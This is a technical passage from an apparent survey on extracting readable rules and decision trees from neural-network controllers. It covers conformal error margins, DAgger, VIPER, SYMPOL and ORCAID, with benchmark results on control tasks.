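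For numerical outputs, conformal prediction can attach a margin of error to a surrogate. Johansson and colleagues cite a companion paper from 2022 on rules with guarantees for regression models. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, is the one that *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) uses. Applied to extracted rules, it works as follows:

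1. Fit the surrogate.
2. Take n new inputs that played no part in the fitting, and query the network on them.
3. Calculate |f(x) − g(x)| for each and sort the results from smallest to largest.
4. For a confidence level of 90%, find 0.9 × (n + 1), round it up to a whole number k, and call the k-th smallest difference d.
5. For any later input, report g(x) ± d.

With 19 new inputs, k is 18, so d is the second-largest difference. If the next input comes from the same source as the other 19, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the differences are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the interval contains the network's output. If d is 3, the first ice-cream rule becomes "if temperature is below 20, then 12 ± 3".

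This reasoning holds for any surrogate and any distribution of errors, though a bad surrogate gets a wide interval. The network's output doesn't need to be random, because the randomness comes from the choice of inputs. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) applies conformal intervals to surrogates of deterministic computer models. Alkhatib, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, use them to bound the error of fast models that imitate a slow explanation method.

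Statisticians also call the 90% here "coverage", but they mean how often the interval contains the right value, not how many inputs have a rule. This 90% is an average over all inputs. Suppose one rule applies to 90% of inputs and is never off by more than 1, while another applies to the remaining 10% and is always off by about 20. An interval of ±1 could then be correct 90% of the time overall but always wrong for the second rule.

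Calculating d separately for each rule solves this. *Conformal Regressors and Predictive Systems* (2022), a tutorial, describes the general method, which sorts inputs into categories and gives each category its own interval. When the categories are rules, the 90% holds within every rule, and a reader can see which rules are precise. But each rule then needs at least nine inputs, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the interval has no limit. If a rule applies to 1% of inputs, collecting nine for it takes about 900 new inputs. The network can label all of them, so the main difficulty is finding realistic inputs.

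*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses a further problem with small samples. The 90% is an average over all the samples a user might have drawn, so the rate for the one they have may be higher or lower. With 19 inputs, there is about an 8% chance that the interval will contain the network's output less than 80% of the time. With 999 inputs, the true rate will usually be within 2 percentage points of 90%.

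The inputs used for the margin must also not be used to make any earlier choice. If someone tries 25 surrogates and keeps the one that does best on these inputs, the differences will be too small, and so will d. It is safest to keep these inputs out of the network's training data too, because a network can behave differently on examples it was trained on. The interval is for the network's output. To get an interval for the true value, the user has to replace f(x) with it in the third step, which again requires labelled data.

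Even a correct 90% interval does not limit how large the other 10% of errors can be. REFANN's bound, which is derived from the weights, applies to every input within its range, but it is available only for small networks. The conformal guarantee also stops holding when the distribution of inputs changes. Exchange rates in a crisis may differ greatly from those of the year before, and a surrogate that controls a machine changes the inputs it later receives.

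## Extracting rules from controllers that choose among a few actions

A choice among a few actions can be treated as a class, so Craven could apply TREPAN without modification to a network that Crites and Barto had trained by Q-learning. The network runs the four lifts of a simulated ten-storey building. It decides whether a lift should stop or continue, using inputs such as how long people have been waiting at each floor and where the other lifts are. The reward penalises long waits. After 60,000 simulated hours of training, the network outperformed the best hand-written dispatching methods.

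Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours of downward traffic and recorded 16,623 states, each with the action the network chose. The tree he extracted has four internal nodes, whose tests contain 14 conditions in total. He then ran the network for another 30 hours under each of three traffic patterns and counted how often the tree would have chosen the same action.

| Traffic | Fidelity (%) |
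|---|---|
| Downward only | 89.4 |
| Downward and upward | 90.8 |
| Downward and twice as much upward | 91.9 |

Fidelity is no lower on the two patterns missing from the training data. However, Craven gives no baseline, such as the fidelity of a tree that always chose the network's more common action.

Craven also plotted the network's two Q-values for a random sample of states. The tree's disagreements with the network were tightly clustered where "stop" and "continue" had nearly equal Q-values, and the tree almost always matched the network where one action was clearly better. His exchange-rate test lacked this kind of direct check. He suggests giving the tree a third class, "either", for states where the network's Q-values for the two actions are close.

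He does not report how long passengers would wait if the tree ran the lifts. The near-equal Q-values are encouraging, but a Q-value describes what happens if the network takes over after a single action. The tree would make every decision, and about one in ten might differ from the network's. It could also create situations that never arose in the network's runs, such as a long queue on a floor that the lifts keep passing.

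### How mistakes add up over a run

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which comes from earlier work by two of them. They count costs instead of rewards, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If the surrogate disagrees with the network in a share ε of the states that the network visits, then over a run of T steps:

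cost of the surrogate ≤ cost of the network + T²ε

The surrogate passes through the same states as the network would until the two first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in the run is at most T × ε. After that, the surrogate could be in any state, and it can lose at most 1 on each remaining step, or T in total. Its expected loss is therefore at most T²ε.

Suppose a robot follows a raised track for 100 steps. Each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an obstacle that the network steers around and the surrogate doesn't. The surrogate then falls off and stays off for that step and every later one. On average it spends about 4.9 steps off the track, and the bound is 10. Over 200 steps, the average is about 18.8 and the bound is 40, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the time off the track. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the averages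 would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The bound soon stops being informative as runs get longer. With 1% disagreement and 100 steps, it allows an extra loss of 100, the most that any controller could lose. With 10% disagreement, as in the lift test, it rules out nothing for runs of ten steps or more.

The bound is so pessimistic because it doesn't assume that the network is good or that mistakes can be reversed. It does require ε to be the true rate over all the states that the network would meet under the conditions the surrogate will face. The faulty thermostat from the first section had 100% fidelity on the recorded states only because nobody opened a window during the recording, so its true ε was above zero.

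Ross and colleagues also observed the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human drove a kart around a track that floats in space, and the researchers fitted a linear steering formula to the human's actions. The controller kept falling off the track, and more laps of data didn't help, because the human's laps were all very similar and rarely included recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position for which it had no examples.

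### DAgger: querying the network on the surrogate's own states

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. With a network as the teacher, it works like this:

1. Run the network, record the states it visits and the actions it chooses, and fit a first surrogate to them.
2. Let the surrogate control the system for several runs, and record the states it visits.
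3. Query the network for the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these states and actions to all the data collected so far.
5. Fit a new surrogate to the combined data, and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in a separate test.

Say someone opens a window while the faulty thermostat is in control. The temperature falls to 17, 16, 15 and so on, and the network labels each of these states "on". The next surrogate then has many examples of a cold room. If the network had been in control, it would have heated the room at once, and the data might contain only one reading of 17. But if no window opens during the runs, DAgger won't find the fault either.

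On the kart track, with one lap of new data per round, DAgger's controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. In the Mario game, it travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,250 units long. Early surrogates can waste data by getting stuck in places that a better one would never reach, so DAgger can let the teacher choose some of the actions during the runs, with a probability that shrinks each round. Halving that probability each round raised the average distance slightly, to 3,030 units, but reducing it by only a tenth each round slowed learning.

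DAgger requires a teacher that can give its action in any state, so recorded demonstrations are not enough (*The Blindfolded Controller*, 2026). A human teacher would have to label thousands of unfamiliar situations, which a network can do in seconds. DAgger also requires a system in which a bad surrogate can fail safely, often a simulator, and this requirement is usually harder to meet. The loop also works when actions are numbers, and Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) use it for such controllers in *ORCAID*.

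DAgger comes with a better guarantee than plain imitation:

cost of the surrogate ≤ cost of the network + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. In the thermostat example, leaving the heater off once at 18 degrees adds 4 points to the total cost, regardless of the length of the run, because the network then brings the room back to 20. When mistakes are this easy to correct, the extra cost grows in proportion to T. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the middle term is 0.2, compared with 10 for plain imitation. For the robot on the raised track, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

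The two bounds also use different values of ε. In DAgger's bound, ε is the lowest average disagreement that any surrogate of the permitted kind could achieve on the states collected over all the rounds. If eight rules can't describe what the network does in those states, ε stays large however many rounds DAgger runs.

The proof requires a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single surrogate chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this by assuming a strongly convex loss, which rises more and more steeply as the surrogate's parameters move away from their best values. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof shows only that one of the surrogates is good, so the last step has to test them. Linear formulas can satisfy the convexity condition but decision trees can't, so the guarantee doesn't cover trees, and the case for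 using DAgger with them rests on experiments.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad, although Craven's plot shows that many may hardly matter. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove an exact formula for what disagreements cost. (Osbert Bastani also co-designed the 2017 extraction method that samples from bell curves.) If Q stands for the network's Q-values, then on average over runs:

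return of the network − return of the surrogate = sum over the surrogate's steps of (Q of the network's action − Q of the surrogate's action)

Suppose a room is at 18 degrees with three minutes left, and the surrogate never turns the heater on. The temperature falls to 17, 16 and then 15, for a return of −12, while the network's return is −2. The differences between the two Q-values on the surrogate's three steps are 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the 10-point difference between the returns.

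The sum runs over the states the surrogate visits. Craven found that the differences were small in the states the network visits. If they are just as small in the states the tree would visit, the tree would run the lifts almost as well as the network.

VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues built on this idea, gives each state a weight:

weight = Q of the network's action − lowest Q of any action

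The table shows the weights for three temperatures in the thermostat example, each with three minutes left.

| Temperature | Q of "on" | Q of "off" | Network's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | −2 | off | 0 |
| 19 | −1 | −3 | on | 2 |
| 17 | −3 | −9 | on | 6 |

VIPER runs DAgger's loop with one extra step. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the collected data, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. CART then fits an ordinary tree to this sample. Suppose the data contain 50 states at 20 degrees, 48 at 19 and 2 at 17. The states at 17 degrees make up 2% of the data but about 11% of the new sample, so a small tree is more likely to handle them correctly.

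The sample no longer contains any states at 20 degrees, so the tree may choose any action there. As with the two thermostats in the first section, this matters only if the tree is meant to explain the network.

When a network outputs a probability for each action instead of a Q-value, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability. If the network gives one action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the weight is the difference between the logarithms, about 2.2. This weight measures how much more probable the network makes one action than the other, which need not match how much reward the wrong action would lose.

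### When the weights mislead

Bastani and colleagues describe an artificial, corridor-like task to show why counting disagreements can fail. In a version with specific numbers, the network starts in the middle, walks left, and turns through a side door just before the left end to collect 30 points. The right end is worth 29.5 points and the left end is worth nothing. Suppose the surrogate may have only one rule, either "always go left" or "always go right".

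"Always left" matches the network at every step until the door, which it misses, and gets 0 points. "Always right" disagrees with the network all the way to the end of the corridor but gets 29.5 points. "Always left" is therefore a much better surrogate when judged by fidelity. The exact formula reverses the ranking, with a loss of 30 for "always left" and 0.5 for "always right".

VIPER's weights don't solve this problem, because they depend on how many points the worst possible action would lose, whichever action the surrogate would actually take. In this task, trying to go through a door where there is none ends the run with no points, so the worst action loses 30 points everywhere along the corridor. All the weights are therefore equal, and VIPER would still choose "always left". A tree learner that used a separate loss for each action would choose "always right", since walking right by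 mistake loses nothing as long as the network can still turn back.

With more than two actions, the weight can exaggerate how much a mistake matters. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10 even if the surrogate would only ever confuse the first two, a difference of 0.1. This problem doesn't arise with two actions, because the worst action is the only possible mistake.

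Bastani and colleagues' bound replaces DAgger's uTε with Tε and redefines ε as the weighted disagreement. It is tighter than DAgger's when the surrogate is accurate in the critical states, where one mistake loses most of the remaining reward. Both bounds assume a convex loss, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs therefore doesn't apply to the trees VIPER produces.

### VIPER's results

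Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from four controllers. The number of rules in the table is the number of leaves, which is half the number of nodes, rounded up.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 | 385 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | 16 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | 4,879 |

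On the first three tasks, the trees get the highest possible return. For Atari Pong, the network works from the screen image, but the tree receives measurements such as the position and speed of the ball and the paddle, so someone has to supply those measurements before a readable tree is possible. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot whose actions are numbers, and its tree gets 96% of the network's return.

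Bastani and colleagues also compared VIPER with DAgger on Atari Pong. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each level of return, which is points won minus points lost.

| Return | VIPER: nodes | DAgger: nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The difference probably arises because the paddle's movements matter only at certain moments, and DAgger uses most of its splits on the rest of the game. Achieving a perfect score also makes the rule set less readable. In the table, 16 rules are enough to draw level with the opponent and 64 are enough for a return of 20, but the last point requires another 321.

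A person can't take in 385 rules, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a program could prove safe, and such a program can handle far more rules than a person. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which has the same aim, also uses large trees, each with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

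### A comparison across 40,000 small controllers

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 surrogates to existing networks. The surrogates were small trees, trees with oblique splits, linear formulas and very small networks. They collected the training data either from the network's runs alone, with DAgger, or with VIPER's weighting.

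Plain imitation, which trains only on data from the network's own runs, led to lower returns than DAgger on both classic control tasks, such as cart-pole, and simulated robots. Each method had the same number of training states, so this result supports the theory. On four Atari games, VIPER's weighting did better than DAgger. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers ran each method only five times and didn't test plain imitation. The averages also combine results from all four kinds of surrogate, so they don't show how much trees in particular gained.

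The best surrogates almost always matched the network on the classic tasks. On the robots and the Atari games, the average surrogate did much worse than the network. Small surrogates solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in this version, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Trees did best on the Atari games, and the very small networks did best on the classic tasks.

### Trees trained directly on reward

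Training a tree directly on the reward also gives a readable controller, but in 2018 this looked worse than extracting one from a network. Bastani and colleagues tested fitted Q iteration, an older method that repeatedly refits a tree as it gathers experience. On cart-pole, it reached a return of only 104.3 after 200,000 runs, while VIPER's tree reached the full 200.

Trees are hard to train this way because reinforcement learning usually improves a controller through many small adjustments. Changing a network's weights slightly also changes its outputs slightly, so the algorithm can calculate in which direction to adjust the weights. In a tree, a slight change to a threshold usually changes no action, while a new test at the top can send most states to different leaves.

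*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that avoids this problem. The controller always acts with an ordinary tree, but when the algorithm calculates how to adjust the tree, it ignores the rounding that turns each test into a yes or a no, as if the tree's output changed smoothly. A separate network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished controller doesn't need it. To keep training stable, the algorithm collects more experience between adjustments as training goes on.

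Marton and colleagues compared these trees with trees extracted using a simplified form of DAgger and VIPER, with a maximum depth of 5 or 8 levels. The figures are average returns over 25 runs. The last five tasks are small grid worlds, and in the lava tasks the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava.

| Task | Network | Trained on reward | DAgger, depth 5 | DAgger, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 8 |
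|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 457 | 480 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −200 | −169 |
| Empty room | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.651 | 0.845 |
| Door and key | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| Lava gap, small | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Lava gap, large | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.456 | 0.801 |
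| DistShift (lava) | 0.951 | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 |

VIPER's weighting makes little difference here, helping slightly on cart-pole and hurting slightly on the lunar lander. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports the same VIPER figures, so it isn't independent evidence. The contrast with Atari Pong may come from the tasks, because weighting should help most when a few moments decide the outcome. The trees that reached high scores in Pong were also mostly larger than these.

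According to Marton and colleagues, VIPER's perfect cart-pole score from 2018 comes from an easier version of the task, with less randomness and runs of 200 steps instead of 500. It therefore doesn't contradict the lower scores in this table.

The trees trained on reward do clearly better than the extracted trees on cart-pole, the lunar lander, the empty room and the large lava gap. On the other four tasks, the extracted trees are about as good or slightly better. No tree lands the spacecraft reliably, as none reaches the return of 200 at which Kohler and colleagues count the task as solved. On the large lava gap, the network is mediocre, so a tree extracted from it is unlikely to do much better.

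Size doesn't explain the advantage of direct training. On five control tasks, two of them with continuous actions, the directly trained trees averaged 50.5 nodes, compared with 60.3 for the depth-5 DAgger trees and 291.6 for the depth-8 DAgger trees. However, Marton and colleagues were testing their own method and tuned its settings over 60 trials. They also tuned the networks but report the extracted trees at only two depths.

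Their results also suggest that a network's return is a poor predictor of how easily a tree can copy it. When they trained the cart-pole network with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, it again scored 500, but the depth-8 DAgger tree scored 223 instead of 476. They suspect, but didn't test, that the second network's behaviour was less settled.

### Why a good network can yield a poor tree

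*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs badly when no tree of the permitted size can approximate the network well. The network may use a strategy that needs hundreds of rules, while a different strategy that needs only ten would earn almost as much. Training on reward can find the simpler strategy. In the corridor, it would find "always right", which earns 29.5 points. Imitating the network closely would not produce that rule.

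Work on finding the best possible small trees supports this. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, although much smaller than DAgger's, don't offer the best return for their size. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) describes an alternative that significantly outperforms VIPER, especially for small trees. Direct training also has limits. *SPOT* (2025) notes that methods that soften a tree to adjust it gradually don't guarantee the best tree either.

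Much of the disadvantage of extraction seems to disappear when the tree can be large. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and on most tasks the extracted trees earned about as much reward as their networks. The main exceptions were two simulated robots with continuous actions. On the lunar lander, the tree did much better than its network, possibly because the network was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. These trees tend to grow to whatever size is allowed, and the cart-pole tree became far larger than the task required.

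If a controller has to be small enough to read, the evidence therefore favours training a tree on reward, at least on tasks where such training is practical. Like rules learned directly from data, a tree trained this way can't explain an existing network. But because the tree is itself the controller in use, readers can be certain which rules the controller follows.

Marton and colleagues trained a tree directly on the DistShift task, keeping the goal and the lava in the same places throughout training. The tree solved the task, but its rules showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did agents with unreadable controllers. A new tree trained with the goal and the lava in random positions solved the changed tasks too. If the wall-following rules had come from a tree extracted from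 a network, a reader would first have had to check that the network followed them as well.

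## Extracting rules from controllers with continuous actions

Many controllers output a number, such as a steering angle or a motor's force, instead of choosing from a list of actions. Fidelity then depends on how close the rules' outputs are to the controller's, instead of how often their actions match. VIPER's weights don't carry over to such controllers, because computing them requires finding the lowest Q-value among infinitely many actions.

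Suppose the thermostat could change the room's temperature by any amount between −1 and +1 degree a minute, and the network always moved it as close to 20 degrees as it could. At 18 degrees with three minutes left, the network's return is −1. A first step of +0.9 instead of +1 lowers the return by 0.2, to −1.2. At 20 degrees, an error of the same size (+0.1 instead of 0) lowers the return by only 0.1. The difference between two Q-values still gives the exact loss in return from each mistake, but the squared error is the same for both. VIPER's weights would not correct this even if someone computed them, because they depend on the worst possible action, while a fitted surrogate is usually only slightly wrong.

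Many controllers also set several numbers at once, such as the forces on the half-cheetah robot's six joints. Dividing each joint's force into five levels would turn the actions back into classes, but with 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A method can instead fit a separate surrogate for each action, or use one set of regions with a formula for every action in each region. Each separate surrogate can split where its own action changes, but a reader then has to consult six rule lists to learn what the robot does in one state.

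### How ORCAID builds its rules

ORCAID, the 2026 method that uses DAgger for continuous actions, has one set of regions for all the actions, divided by oblique splits on weighted sums of the inputs. Others had already fitted oblique trees to controllers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did so for networks trained by two common algorithms, and the method in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* needs only pairs of states and actions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present ORCAID as the first to build oblique rules for continuous actions when some inputs are continuous and others are categories. It works like this:

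1. Run the network, record the states it visits, and scale every continuous input to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Group similar states into clusters and keep only the centre of each cluster.
3. Pick centres at random, add random noise to their continuous inputs, and query the network on the results.
4. Find the oblique split that lets linear formulas on its two sides match the network best.
5. Repeat on each side until the tree reaches a depth limit, a region has too few states, or the formulas there are accurate enough.
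6. In each region, fit a linear formula for every action and drop the terms that hardly matter.
7. Merge neighbouring regions that can share formulas.
8. Let the surrogate control the system, add states where its action is far from the network's, and fit it again.

The clusters keep common states from dominating the fit. A controller that balances a pole spends most of its time with the pole nearly upright, so a raw recording would contain thousands of almost identical states. On the pendulum task, where a motor swings a hanging rod upright and holds it there, ORCAID reduced 20,000 recorded states to 15 cluster centres and made 5,000 queries around them. With only 5 centres, the return of a two-level tree fell from 88% to 57% of the network's.

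ORCAID adds noise to each input independently, which can produce impossible states, as with the greenhouse thermometers that disagreed. Two of the pendulum's inputs are the coordinates of the rod's tip, which always lies on a circle. The noise typically moves each coordinate by about 0.3 rod lengths, so many queries put the tip off that circle. This seems to have done no harm here, since returns with a third of the noise were the same or slightly lower at every depth.

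### Searching for an oblique split

To score a split, ORCAID fits the best linear formula for each action on both sides and measures the errors that remain:

loss = (share of states on the left × error on the left) + (share on the right × error on the right)

The error on each side is the mean squared difference between the formula's output and the network's, averaged over the actions. Dancey's ExMT(b) chose its splits on the same principle, but each split tested only one input, so it could try every candidate. ORCAID's oblique splits can tilt in any direction, so it has to search for a good one instead of trying them all.

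ORCAID first uses principal component analysis to compress the inputs into fewer weighted sums that keep most of their variation. It then generates many random splits. Each split is a line through two randomly chosen states if there are two compressed inputs, or a plane through three if there are three. ORCAID scores all the splits and keeps the best.

If the best random split leaves too much error, ORCAID improves it by differential evolution. This procedure keeps a population of candidate splits and creates new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an existing one if its loss is lower. Finally, ORCAID converts the best split back into a condition on the original inputs.

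### Merging regions and running DAgger

GridREx merges boxes only if the result is another box, whereas ORCAID can merge any two neighbouring regions because it joins their conditions with "or". It then simplifies the combined condition. For example, "A and B, or A and not B" becomes "A".

Two regions may merge if one set of formulas keeps the overall error below a limit or raises the error in each region by less than 5%. The overall error can hide a bad fit in a small region. With a limit of 0.1, a region with 95% of the states and an error of 0.02 could merge with one that has 5% of the states and an error of 1.5, since the average is 0.094. If actions range from −1 to 1, the typical mistake in the small region would be about 1.2.

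ORCAID's version of DAgger keeps only the states in which the surrogate's action is far from the controller's. For a single action between −1 and 1, the two must differ by more than 1. ORCAID clusters these states, adds noise as before and refits the tree. It stops when no such states remain or when the new surrogate gets less reward than the old one. A surrogate that is slightly wrong at every step therefore adds no data until it reaches a state where its error is large.

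### Two rules for Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth to gather enough energy to climb out. The network reads the car's position and velocity and outputs a push to the left (negative) or right (positive). ORCAID reduced one such network to two rules that perform as well as the network does:

```
if condition A, B or C holds   then push = 0.8 × position + 0.4
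if none of them holds          then push = 0.6 × position − 0.5 × velocity − 0.9
```

A, B and C are limits on position, velocity or a weighted sum of the two. Both inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the push is always positive under the first rule and always negative under the second. The three conditions therefore determine the direction of the push, and the formulas adjust only its strength.

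Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give this rule set a size of 16:

- 5 coefficients in the conditions (2, 2 and 1)
- 6 uses of conditions (3 in each rule)
- 5 coefficients in the formulas, including their constants (2 and 3)

This count leaves out the three thresholds that the conditions compare their sums with, but writing the second rule as "otherwise" would remove three uses of conditions.

### Results on nine control tasks

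Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine simulated tasks with networks trained by DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). Unlike a Q-learning network, a DDPG network outputs the action itself, so each query directly provides a label. DDPG also trains a second network that estimates the Q-value of any action, but ORCAID doesn't use it.

They compared ORCAID with CART, Cubist and RuleFit, using the same sampling and a DAgger loop for all four. RuleFit takes rules from an ensemble of trees and sums a linear formula and the contributions of all the rules that apply. For each task, they trained three networks, extracted three surrogates from each network with every method, and ran each surrogate 1,000 times. The returns below are percentages of the network's return, averaged over each method's nine surrogates.

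| Task | ORCAID: return | CART: return | Cubist: return | RuleFit: return | ORCAID: size | CART: size | Cubist: size | RuleFit: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 | 99 | 97 | 82 | 24 | 185 | 49 | 61 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 93 | 95 | 60 | 59 | 1,625 | 250 | 43 |
| Lunar lander | 90 | 39 | 88 | 79 | 316 | 4,099 | 1,161 | 137 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84 | 85 | 82 | 78 | 19 | 848 | 27 | 61 |
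| Double pendulum | 103 | 5 | 69 | 7 | 146 | 4,147 | 1,595 | 94 |
| Reacher (arm) | 80 | 56 | 81 | 42 | 457 | 3,328 | 4,820 | 212 |
| Swimmer | 90 | 95 | 101 | 87 | 62 | 2,384 | 2,761 | 109 |
| Hopper | 89 | 17 | 86 | 85 | 720 | 4,238 | 850 | 287 |
| Half-cheetah | 78 | 47 | 85 | 46 | 3,215 | 6,032 | 7,500 | 721 |

Every reward in the pendulum and Reacher tasks is a penalty, so a surrogate that performs worse than the network has a more negative return, and dividing its return by the network's would give more than 100%. The ratio for these tasks is presumably inverted, so 80% on Reacher would mean that the surrogate's total penalty is about 25% larger than the network's.

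ORCAID is the only method that achieves at least 78% of the network's return on every task. Cubist comes close and achieves a higher return than ORCAID on four tasks, with its largest lead on the swimmer. The gap on the half-cheetah is uncertain, because the detailed results list ORCAID at 84% for what appears to be the same set of surrogates. With that figure, Cubist would lead by only one point.

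Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also claim that ORCAID represents the networks more accurately than the other methods. In their results, ORCAID is more accurate than CART and RuleFit on most tasks, but Cubist has a lower squared error than ORCAID on seven of the nine.

The sizes make CART's trees look larger than they are. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues calculate a tree's size by multiplying the number of leaves by the number of inputs and adding the depth of every leaf. A Mountain Car tree with eight leaves gets a size of 40, although it contains only 15 numbers. The tree of size 185 in the table probably has about 27 leaves and 53 numbers, still about twice the size of ORCAID's rules. On the half-cheetah, a tree of size 6,032 would have roughly 200 leaves and 1,400 numbers, so it may be smaller than ORCAID's rule set, although it earns much less reward.

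### When small errors topple the pole

In the double pendulum task, a cart balances two poles, one hinged on top of the other. ORCAID and Cubist have the same squared error on this task, yet ORCAID earns 103% of the network's return and Cubist 69%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say some surrogates do poorly because small deviations affect the poles' stability.

More accurate surrogates did not always balance the poles better. When ORCAID's trees grew from three levels to four, their error fell by about a sixth, but their average return dropped from 103% to 93%. Cubist's error more than halved between 10 rules and 150, but its return rose only from 47% to 57%, and not steadily. The smaller changes may be due to chance, because a single early fall ends a run, which makes averages over nine surrogates noisy.

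On the inverted pendulum, which has only one pole, the simplest surrogate did best. A single Cubist rule with a size of 4 achieved 101% of the network's return. The four-rule Cubist surrogate in the table achieved 82%, although its error was less than half as large. This is unsurprising because one linear formula is a standard engineering solution for a pole near its balance point. Extra rules there can add jumps between formulas without improving control.

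### ORCAID and Cubist at similar sizes

The surrogate sizes in the main table also depend on how large Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let each method's surrogates grow. For the swimmer, they chose Cubist surrogates with up to 110 rules per action, although 10 rules per action already earned 95%. Their detailed results allow a fairer comparison between surrogates of similar size.

| Task | ORCAID: size | ORCAID: return (%) | Cubist: size | Cubist: return (%) |
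|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 24 | 98 | 28 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 59 | 92 | 74 | 78 |
| Lunar lander | 316 | 90 | 429 | 63 |
| Inverted pendulum | 13 | 92 | 4 | 101 |
| Double pendulum | 146 | 103 | about 400 | 59 |
| Reacher | 457 | 80 | about 900 | 73 |
| Swimmer | 244 | 93 | about 200 | 95 |
| Hopper | 720 | 89 | 850 | 86 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,019 | 75 | about 2,200 | 77 |

ORCAID has a clear advantage on the pendulum, the lunar lander, the double pendulum and Reacher. The two methods are about equal on the swimmer, the hopper and the half-cheetah, so ORCAID's much smaller sizes for the swimmer and the half-cheetah in the main table mostly reflect where each method stopped growing its model.

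These results don't show that oblique splits are responsible for ORCAID's advantage, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not test ORCAID with ordinary splits on single inputs. Cubist has such splits, but it also has separate rules for each action and grows them differently. They removed other parts of ORCAID one at a time on two tasks. On the pendulum, replacing the linear formulas with constants lowered the return of a two-level tree from 88% to 65%. Removing DAgger lowered the return from 90% to 72% on the swimmer but made no difference on the pendulum. Merging hardly affected the return but reduced the size of four-level pendulum trees from 130 to 92.

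### Using mirrored rules to find a network's weaknesses

A surrogate can also help find states in which the network itself acts badly. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. Their method uses knowledge about the task to generalise rules. The idea is that a good way to act in one situation should often work in its mirror image. The ORCAID experiments adapt this method to continuous actions.

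The test reverses the sign of one or more inputs in a rule's conditions but leaves the rule's formulas unchanged. The network then runs as usual, except that the mirrored rule sets the action whenever its conditions hold. If the return rises by a statistically significant amount, the network was acting suboptimally in at least some of those states.

In one swimmer example, ORCAID split the states into only two regions. One appears to cover the power stroke, in which the folded body pushes itself forward. Reversing the sign of one joint's angle in the condition gave a region where the same formulas might also apply. A single mirrored rule led to an improvement in 22% of the swimmer experiments when the ORCAID surrogates had one split, and in all of them when the surrogates had up to five levels. The largest gain was 2.5%.

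On the hopper and the half-cheetah, the same test detected improvements in every experiment, of up to 5.8% and 2.9% respectively. It detected none on Reacher with either ORCAID or CART. The procedure tries one rule after another until it finds an improvement, which could produce false positives, but the Reacher result makes it unlikely that many of the other improvements were false.

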